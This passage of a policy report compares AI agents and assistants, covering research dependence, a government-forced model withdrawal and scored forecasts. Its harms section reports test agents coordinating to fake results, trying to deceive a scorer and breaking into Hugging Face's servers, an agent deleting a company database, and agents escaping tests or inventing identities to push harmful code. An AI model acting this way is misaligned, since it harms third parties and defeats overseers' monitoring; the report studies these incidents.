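Dependence is easiest to see inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how much of its researchers' work coding agents now do. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents finished 79% of the assignments to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users.

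These percentages are success rates on work that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not mean that agents do 46% of the research. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they assign. An agent that succeeds more often is more useful, but its success rate doesn't measure how hard it would be for anyone to do the work themselves.

Spending is slightly better evidence. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000. At that growth rate the median would double in about six weeks, slightly slower than the growth Emberson estimated for earlier months from the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, and the value of use can rise simply because researchers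 switch to a more expensive model.

The best measure of dependence comes from a survey in the same study, since none of the other figures show what people would give up to avoid going back. OpenAI asked researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the most advanced coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people. The question was hypothetical, and researchers might answer differently if they had to choose which colleagues to lose. It was also about losing the best agents entirely, and replacing them with good assistants would be a smaller loss.

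The older way of working also shows signs of disappearing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours, where researchers brought technical problems to colleagues, because agents now handle much of that work. The teams could restart these sessions fairly easily this year, but doing so will be harder once newcomers have never attended one and the people who knew the answers have left.

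Outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 staff and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models have probably been improving at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement gave 1.9 times, but 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

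That guess allows a rough calculation of how much Anthropic's research would slow without AI. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without it the pace would fall to 1.2, a loss of 40%. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the present pace, the loss would be about 18%. In either case, the loss from giving up agents alone would be smaller, because some of the help comes from AI used as an assistant, which researchers could keep.

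Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its working methods give it an advantage, since it would otherwise have little reason to hide them.

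This layer could also become entrenched faster than the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to METR's finding of no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If agents help to build better agents, doing without them becomes a greater disadvantage with each model, and a company that gave them up alone would fall behind competitors that kept using them.

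Yet people are still in control. OpenAI said in Fortune that staff set the research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also paused some training after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which shows it can stop part of the work at short notice. However, a pause is much easier than a permanent change because everybody expects to go back to the agents afterwards.

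### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In the most direct test of control, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned 19 days later. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

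The government already had export controls, which restrict what companies supply to foreigners. An executive order the same month had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and said that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless concluded that a licensing system existed in practice, based on the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agreement to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

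Using an existing power saved a lot of time. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. In Washington, one department acted against one company, which ran the models on computers it controlled, so nobody had to persuade customers to stop using them.

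The harm is harder to establish than the dates. Anthropic could not sell its best products for 19 days, and its customers had to use an older Claude model, switch to a competitor or wait. Those who switched probably lost little quality if the leading models were as close in June as in September, when the top three on Epoch AI's index were within four points of each other. Firms that had tuned their software to one model would have had more trouble, because they would have needed to test everything again.

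Uncertainty hurt other companies. They had seen the government use a trade rule to do something an executive order said it was not doing, and they could not look up what would trigger such a move next time. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release details of the arrangement.

The episode is limited evidence about agents and assistants. It removed two models, along with every assistant and agent that ran on them, so it did not push anybody from one design to the other. Customers who fell back on an older model could keep running agents. Nineteen days is also too short to reveal deeper dependence, because a firm can put off work for three weeks without rehiring anybody. Six weeks after the models returned, Anthropic made the more autonomous mode the default in Claude Code. A government can evidently switch off a particular model quickly,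 but it has yet to show that it can change what companies build.

### Models that nobody can recall

The withdrawal worked because the models were hosted. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can change or remove it for everybody at once. An open-weight model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't change or delete those copies, even if it takes down the original files.

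Open-weight models are slightly behind the best hosted ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Acting on its own as an agent, it worked out the weaknesses from software fixes that had not yet reached users.

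If the same gap holds for other skills, banning a hosted agent would keep its abilities off the market for about half a year, until people could download a similar model. Whoever downloads a model also chooses its tools, so even one meant for answering questions can become an agent. Open weights therefore make it nearly impossible to rule out agents altogether, though people can still use assistants.

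Some control remains even here. Large models need expensive hardware, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Governments could place legal duties on companies that rent out computing power, and developers could keep their next model closed. Most ordinary customers will buy a finished product that runs on a hosted model. Steering what most people use is much easier than preventing a determined minority from running agents at home.

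### How long a change would take

As of December 2026, agents are well entrenched in AI companies' research and in the plans of data centre financiers. They are partly entrenched in businesses that have connected agents to their own software, and hardly at all among the public, who still mostly use assistants. Assistants are widely used but easy to leave, as OpenAI's staff found.

In the table, changing agents means replacing them with assistants, and changing assistants means replacing them with agents. The times start when somebody with the power to make the change decides to make it, so passing a new law would take additional time. Everything in the last two columns is judgement.

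| Layer | Design | How long a change would take | Who could make it | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Agents | Months, with the next model; impossible for open-weight copies already downloaded (judgement) | Developers | Developers who compete on long tasks |
| Model training | Assistants | Months, with the next model (judgement) | Developers | Hardly anyone, as one model serves both |
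| Products | Agents | One update, to turn approvals back on (judgement) | Companies that build the product, or a regulator through them | Users who no longer want to approve each step |
| Products | Assistants | One update (measured: Claude Code's new default in August) | Companies that build the product | Customers who must show that a person approved each action |
| Business customers | Agents | Weeks if staff can still do the work, a year or more if they have left (judgement) | Managers | Managers who have already banked the savings |
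| Business customers | Assistants | A year or more at most firms (judgement) | Managers | Staff whose jobs are at risk |
| Computing capacity | Agents | Weeks to give the chips other work, years to recover the money (judgement) | Owners of data centres | Investors and lenders |
| Computing capacity | Assistants | Weeks (judgement) | Owners of data centres | Everyday users, if prices rise |
| AI companies' research | Agents | Days for a pause, months or longer for a lasting change (judgement) | AI companies, or a government acting on all of them | Any company whose competitors carry on |
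| AI companies' research | Assistants | About ten months (measured, across all of OpenAI's staff) | AI companies | Hardly anyone, as most staff have already switched |

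## Checking how well the effects were foreseen

According to the prediction horn, people cannot know enough about a technology's effects early on to justify steering it. For assistants and agents, this claim can be checked against what writers have argued publicly since at least 2012 about which design would win and what harm agents would do.

### Rules for scoring a prediction

A prediction has to be public and dated, so that nobody can improve it afterwards. In 2016, for example, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that economic pressure would turn assistants into agents. Gwern has since revised the essay, which now discusses GPT-3, a model from 2020, and cites research from 2022. Only what Gwern wrote in 2016 counts as foresight about the years that followed.

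A prediction also has to be specific enough for somebody to act on. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes how AI could improve cooperation and how it could worsen conflict, and leaves open whether it will make societies more or less equal. Hardly any outcome could prove these predictions wrong, although this is a sensible way to set a research agenda, which was the paper's aim.

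Evidence about what happened should come from someone other than the forecaster. For the predictions below, it comes mostly from usage data, product announcements and tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own purposes.

Even with these rules, hindsight biases the scoring, because anyone judging old predictions in 2026 knows that coding agents succeeded. Gwern's examples of people being removed from the loop include share trading, military drones and chess. A reader could have accepted all of them and still expected office workers to keep using assistants rather than agents, so reading the essay as a forecast of Claude Code makes it look more specific than it was.

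The six documents are also a biased sample, because people mostly reread predictions that came true or started a famous argument, so they cannot give a success rate. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls several exaggerated forecasts about other technologies. Some writers expected machine-made content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. Others expected recommendation algorithms to trap everyone in filter bubbles, or targeted advertising to control people's behavior.

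A good warning can also look inaccurate because it prevented the harm. Lazar thinks this happened with algorithms that discriminate against minorities. The harm has been smaller than the research literature gave reason to fear, and he credits the researchers who exposed the biases early and proposed remedies. He may well be right, but any failed warning could be defended this way, so the claim needs evidence that somebody changed a system because of the warning.

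### The argument over "tool AI", 2012 to 2019

The debate began when donors repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a superintelligent AI whose goals suited humanity. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, advised donors not to fund the institute. One of his reasons was that it had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool" and which is similar to an assistant.

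Karnofsky described two kinds of program, a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool, since it scores the possible routes and leaves the driving to the user. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can write the step that displays the action and leave out the step that carries it out. Nearly all software already worked as a tool, so he thought the tool should be the "default picture" of how advanced AI would work.

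Some people had objected that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. He also gave a probability of over 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He gave no date and no way to settle the question, so this prediction can't be scored even though it includes a number.

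One early reply, *Tools versus agents*, accepted that tools are very effective for finding a route, but expected agents to be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. It added that a tool's plans would tend to bring people back to it for more advice, because a plan goes better when the system that made it also oversees it. If so, people can come to rely on an assistant too.

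The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller answer in *Superintelligence* (2014). A tool that solves very hard problems has to search an enormous range of possible solutions, and it may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. The search may also involve planning, for instance about how to get more computing power, and the tool then behaves much like an agent. Bostrom suggested that building a superintelligence openly as an agent could even make it more predictable, as long as its designers kept its values separate from its beliefs.

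Most of this remains untested, since nobody has built a superintelligent tool. Models have found plans that nobody asked for. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 could run commands during that test, so the case is weak evidence about a system that only displays answers. The suggestion about predictable agents has not helped so far, because training does not produce a separate list of values that an engineer could inspect.

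### Why Gwern expected agents to win

The economic one of Gwern's two arguments rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves a sixth of the total time. If a later system does the job in 5 minutes, the whole process takes 15, and dropping the check saves two thirds. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI gets faster, even if the person checks as quickly as before.

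Something similar happened in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of a computer. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern allowed that law or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

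The other argument was that agents would be more intelligent. An agent can do anything a tool does by limiting itself to giving answers, so with enough training it should never do worse. It can also choose what to study and how long to think. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

This second argument has a mixed record. Language models gained most of their general knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, an extremely passive way to learn. Developers then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. According to Lazar, models trained this way can spend more effort on harder problems and backtrack from a bad line of reasoning. This development fits Gwern's view better, although a model can do both and still only answer questions.

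### Why Drexler expected services

Drexler (2019) doubted in *Reframing Superintelligence* that competition called for open-ended agents. People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. If AI speeds up the development of new AI services, a large collection of them can eventually do everything a single superintelligent agent could. The collection would also be easier to test, because engineers could examine each part and have independent systems check one another's work.

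Drexler expected AI agents to exist, but said at the EA Global conference in 2018 that they "are not central, they are products". He thought a self-modifying agent with broad goals of its own was unnecessary, and the practical incentives to build one looked "surprisingly weak" to him. He still considered it likely that somebody would build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so.

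This forecast is hard to score because Drexler's category of services is so wide. It includes agents with bounded tasks, a service that coordinates all the others through a single interface, and even the service of building dangerous agents. A customer could hardly tell some of these from the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. Only his more definite claims, about specialised components, the automation of AI research and the value of human oversight, are worth scoring.

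### Two forecasts of harm, 2023 and 2024

By 2023 the question had moved from which design would win to how agents would affect people. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik, Markelius and colleagues (2023) named four properties that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination: working from instructions that leave the method open, affecting the world without a person in between, pursuing a goal, and planning over long periods. They expected such systems to cause harms that are spread across society or slow to appear, often at the expense of people who are already badly off. They also warned that people might collectively lose control over decisions they had gradually handed over.

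A group led by Google DeepMind followed with *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024). It defines an assistant as a system that plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user, which this report has so far called an agent, so the title is misleading for anyone choosing between the two designs. The group discussed misplaced trust, emotional attachment, manipulation, loss of privacy, unequal access, and problems between assistants that act for different people. They made recommendations to developers and policymakers as well as researchers.

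Both works appeared before agents had spread far, even inside OpenAI.

### How the six predictions did

The scores are judgements. The incidents and studies behind the entries on harm need a proper comparison of their own.

| Prediction | What it led readers to expect | By December 2026 | Score | What a decision-maker could have done with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Advanced AI works as a tool by default | The same models power both designs; agents lead in programming, assistants among the public | Right that the designs are separable, wrong so far about the default in programming | Withhold money from agent builders and pay for security |
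| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | A powerful enough tool plans like an agent | Models that can act have found unwanted plans; no superintelligent tool exists | Mostly untested | Distrust the label "tool", but little else |
| Gwern, 2016 | Competition pushes people out of the loop | Claude Code acts without asking by default on most plans; under 1% of personal OpenAI accounts used Codex in a month | Right about direction, silent about date | Expect voluntary restraint to weaken, with no idea when |
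| Drexler, 2019 | Many bounded services made of specialised parts | Companies sell agents for particular jobs, nearly all built on three families of general models | Right about many products, wrong about what lies beneath them | Limit tasks instead of banning agents |
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Four properties together bring slow, widespread harm | Products such as OpenClaw combine all four; slow harms are hard to judge yet | Right about the systems, open on the harms | Limit one of the properties, without knowing how far |
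| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Misplaced trust and unequal access, among many other harms | Most testers let a planted dangerous command through; businesses use agents far more than individuals do | Right about trust; unequal use does not prove unequal access | Design against each hazard, without a ranking by size |

Gwern and Drexler seem to contradict each other on human checks. Gwern expected overseers to lose the ability to check an AI's choices, and to spoil more of them than they corrected. Drexler wrote that in design work, effective human oversight adds value and is not an impediment. The figures from Claude Code support Gwern on approving each step and Drexler on reviewing a plan, since users approved nearly every single action but often rejected a plan for a whole job. Somebody who took both seriously in 2019 might have advised companies to ask people fewer and larger questions,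 which still looks like good advice.

Karnofsky's mistake is instructive because he reasoned carefully. He imagined that agents would come from a programmer who ignored conventional wisdom out of greed. Instead, ordinary companies sold them as a convenience and removed one approval at a time after testing what happened. Karnofsky had described almost the same procedure as safe. He wrote that developers could let a tool skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. He applied this only to gathering data, but the same reasoning works for editing a file or sending an e-mail. Once enough approvals are removed this way, the tool has become an agent without anybody deciding to build one.

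Drexler's mistake would have mattered more to a regulator. He expected general ability to come from combining many specialised systems, and thought that getting it from a single agent would take conceptual breakthroughs. Language models soon put broad ability into a single system, which companies then adapted to different jobs. A regulator who had followed him in 2019 might have set up one approval process for translation services and another for programming services, and then found the same model behind both. The unit he wanted people to test turned out to be mostly the product built around the model. Regulating that product is still useful, but the abilities that make it dangerous are in the model.

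### Knowing the kind, the date and the size

These predictions were most successful at identifying kinds of harm. By 2024, published predictions included people no longer checking AI systems' work, systems finding plans nobody wanted, and some damage being slow and hard to trace. Other kinds of harm may still be missing from every list, as smog was from predictions about cars in 1908.

None of the six gave a useful date. A funder convinced by Gwern in 2016 would have waited about nine years for agents to become common even inside OpenAI, and a law written in the meantime would have had to regulate products that did not exist. Dates remain hard to predict because software can change faster than people's habits. Lazar points out that a company can deliver a new AI model to billions of people through an ordinary software update, but Narayanan and Kapoor, whom he cites, argue that research often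 takes a long time to become useful products. Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code on a single day, yet most people with an OpenAI account had still not tried its agent that summer.

Almost no one in this debate predicted how large the effects would be. Nobody estimated how much money agents would lose, how many jobs would disappear, or how many people would be hurt. The peers of 1908 similarly had a count of one year's deaths but no idea how many cars would follow.

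How much this matters depends on the cost of the measure used to steer the technology. The measure is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, or r × H > C. H is the expected harm without the measure, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is its cost, including the benefits people give up.

In an invented example, a rule that a person must approve large payments costs £1 million a year and prevents half the losses from mistaken payments. It pays for itself if those losses would otherwise exceed £2 million a year. A ban on purchasing agents prevents all the losses but costs £1 billion a year, so it pays for itself only if they would otherwise exceed £1 billion. If the best available forecast puts the losses between £5 million and £500 million a year, it is very imprecise but still good enough to justify adopting the payment rule and rejecting the ban.

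To steer a technology early with measures that impose little burden, a decision-maker therefore needs to know the kind of harm and a rough lower limit on its size. More burdensome measures require a much better estimate of size. Predicting when the technology will become entrenched matters less than it seems, because a decision-maker can watch entrenchment as it happens. In 2024 a regulator could have read the DeepMind report and seen that few firms depended on agents yet.

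Judging by this record, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects is a weak objection to modest measures and a strong objection to drastic ones. The case of leaded petrol suggests the same, since Yandell Henderson knew the kind of harm in the 1920s and the problem was not a lack of better forecasting. A modest rule can protect against a harm that nobody has thought of only by luck.

### Looking only as far as the horizon

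Lazar recommends that ethicists improve early knowledge by staying within the "technological horizon", his term for the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI systems and society. They should take an ability that an extension of today's systems might plausibly acquire, imagine it in today's institutions, and ask which harms or benefits it would make more likely. They should not try to predict how everything will turn out.

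Lazar applies this to agents. In April 2025 he thought they might stall for years because they were too unreliable, might soon handle a computer about as well as a competent person, or might go far beyond that. He did not have to choose, since each possibility can be examined separately. He noted that agents would enter an economy in which a few large technology firms already hold great power over their users, and inferred that agents would tend to concentrate that power further. Nearly all the leading agent products now rest on three families of models, which is consistent with his inference, though assistants depend on the same three.

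He thinks this kind of work is most valuable where progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone can influence them. The last condition sets AI apart from human cloning, where ethicists can advise on whether to go ahead but can rarely change the technology itself. Developers can build safety measures into an agent, and will choose them partly based on the effects they expect.

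The problem is that deciding where the horizon lies itself requires a forecast. Lazar argues that even AI that transforms every sector of society is probably within it, because such systems will resemble today's and the wider world is fairly stable, though he admits that reasonable experts disagree. A horizon set that far out still allows a great deal of speculation.

Assuming that society stays the same also leaves out the effects of agents that are hardest to foresee, which come from people adjusting to them, like the clerk who stops reading or the seller who redesigns a shop for software buyers. Lazar acknowledges this problem for transformative AI. He argues that if it will affect everything, it is better to trace step by step how society would change, which is also risky but less so than assuming no change. His method seems sound for the more modest job of finding kinds of harm, though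 it does not estimate their size and was not meant to.

### Experiments in simulated futures

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose measuring people's reactions to a technology before it exists. Researchers place participants in a simulation of a possible future, vary one feature at a time between groups, and record what participants do as well as what they say. The simulation can be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a staged room. In some studies, a hidden person plays the part of a machine that nobody can build yet.

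Their best-known example concerns driverless cars that cannot avoid a crash. Early studies with written scenarios found that people want such cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but prefer to buy one that protects its passengers. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world.

Years before companies put AI agents into customer service, researchers in other experiments had people play repeated games in which each side gains by cooperating but can also take advantage of the other. Rahwan and colleagues report that people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. If sellers feel the same way, a household might get a worse deal through its purchasing agent than in person. None of the six predictions mentions this specific effect, and a company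 could test for it before launching a product.

The method could also test whether people keep their skills, a question that surveys of Claude users have left open. Researchers could give one group in a mock office an assistant and another an agent, let them work for several weeks, then take both systems away and compare how well the groups do the job alone.

Rahwan and colleagues give three good reasons to doubt such results. People may be bad at acting as they would in the future, the real technology may differ from the simulated one, and society may change in the meantime. Better simulations help only with the first problem. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, which no earlier experiment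 would have shown.

For these reasons they advise studying technologies that have at least a small working prototype and moderate effects that show up quickly. Agents easily meet the first condition. But the effects that matter most for steering them, such as firms laying off staff or competitors copying one another, take years and involve whole industries, so a laboratory cannot reproduce them.

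Rahwan and colleagues begin by imagining that scientists had simulated social media before it existed and discovered its effects on self-esteem and political anger. The right features to simulate are easy to name now, but those scientists would have had to guess them. Rahwan and colleagues also warn that decision-makers may fixate on precise numbers that are very uncertain. An experiment of this kind can show that a harm is possible and roughly how people bring it about. That is enough to justify a modest precaution, but a figure from a mock office should not settle whether to ban anything.

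## Comparing the evidence of harm from agents and from assistants

Published forecasts had described most of these harms by 2024, and both designs have since caused some of them. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often do harm through their users, while agents often do it directly. An agent's mistake therefore tends to appear as an incident with a date and a log, whereas an assistant's harm is often a small change in the thinking, feelings or work of many people, which researchers may need an experiment to detect. Counting incidents thus makes agents look worse than assistants, and counting experiments does the reverse.

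### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, give detailed accounts. The second is by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment, and looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their text, but they report no important redactions beyond those they mention.

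The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. Agents gradually turned that system into a message board, and some agents reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed.

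On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up a new board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code for any task without solving it. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the code, so they looked for ways to deceive it. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login details exposed online. About 700 agents eventually joined the break-in, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had got the code.

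The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Its later report, quoted on the skybrian-links blog, says the only customer content they reached was test solutions in five datasets. But their access went beyond customer content, since they also held credentials for the company's internal messaging. Separately, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

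Hugging Face discovered the break-in within days, using AI software that sorts security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and a day later the company traced the attack to its agents. It already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

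Afterwards OpenAI locked away the internal model that had led the attack and paused some training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also training models to stop and report when a task is impossible. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the agents received, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording contributed to the attack.

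The incident is weaker evidence about the agents that people can buy. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. This is the company's own figure, from a test it designed knowing what had happened. Still, the break-in is mainly evidence of what capable agents may do under weak controls.

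### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many headlines called the agents "rogue", but several writers object to the word. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that the failure was human, because people built a test that defined success as reaching an objective, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated the model. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased internal model. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but that the word does not mean the model had developed malicious goals.

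The records support much of this criticism. The agents' written reasoning is mostly about passing a test, and shows no grudge against Hugging Face. But the test's design cannot fully explain their behaviour, because agents in similar positions behaved differently. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, though they recognised it was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI quotes other agents that refused. One agent first objected to attacking a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

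Buckley's explanation is as good a reason for caution about agents as the headlines are, so the dispute matters less for the choice between designs than it might seem. Relaxing a safeguard and setting an impossible task are ordinary human mistakes. A model that could only display text would have responded to them with a wrong solution or a plan for cheating, and a person would have had to carry out the plan.

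Techdirt describes another case, in which an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute invented fake identities to persuade a real volunteer to accept harmful code. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but they don't establish how often it occurs, because that would require knowing how many runs passed without trouble.

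### Data loss in ordinary use

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports, based on the founder's account, that one command erased the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The hosting company later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

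This is a single anecdote, and a tired employee could have sent the same command. With an assistant, someone would at least have had the chance to read the command before it ran. The host's remedy, a delay before deletion, protects the customer whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

Most of what agents do is easier to undo than this. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, and only 0.8% were judged irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in one sample, and Claude could not see how each one turned out. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, looked permanent for a while but turned out to be reversible.

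### What developers disclose about their agents

Little public information exists on how often agents fail. For the latest AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 products disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 products had no public information about outside testing. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself. The others had at most a report on the underlying model, which leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

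Claude Code had information in all eight categories, while two products had it in only one. Chat products with agent features were missing information in 44% of entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms. Browser agents and deployed business agents also tend to work with the least supervision. The researchers found no documented way to stop four products that can run by themselves.

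These figures describe public documents at the end of 2025, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Many of the same companies also sell assistants, but the figures cover only agents, so the Index cannot show whether these companies disclose more about their assistants.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The most serious allegations so far concern chatbots that take no action in the outside world. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, a Florida mother blamed the company behind Character.AI for the death of her 14-year-old son. She said he had become intensely attached to one of the invented characters that users can talk to on the service. Other families brought similar cases. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. It agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026, and no court has decided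 whether its chatbots caused the deaths.

Character.AI's chatbots offer companionship rather than help with tasks, but they count as assistants if the distinction is based on who acts. General assistants have faced similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. Requiring a person to approve each action would not prevent the alleged harm in these cases, because it comes from the conversation.

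Lawsuits cannot show how common the problem is. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this would be about 1.2 million people. Attachment is not always harmful, and OpenAI used its own software to make the classification.

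*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the best-known experiment. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Whatever their assignment, people who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether moderate use did any harm.

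### Agreement with users' mistakes

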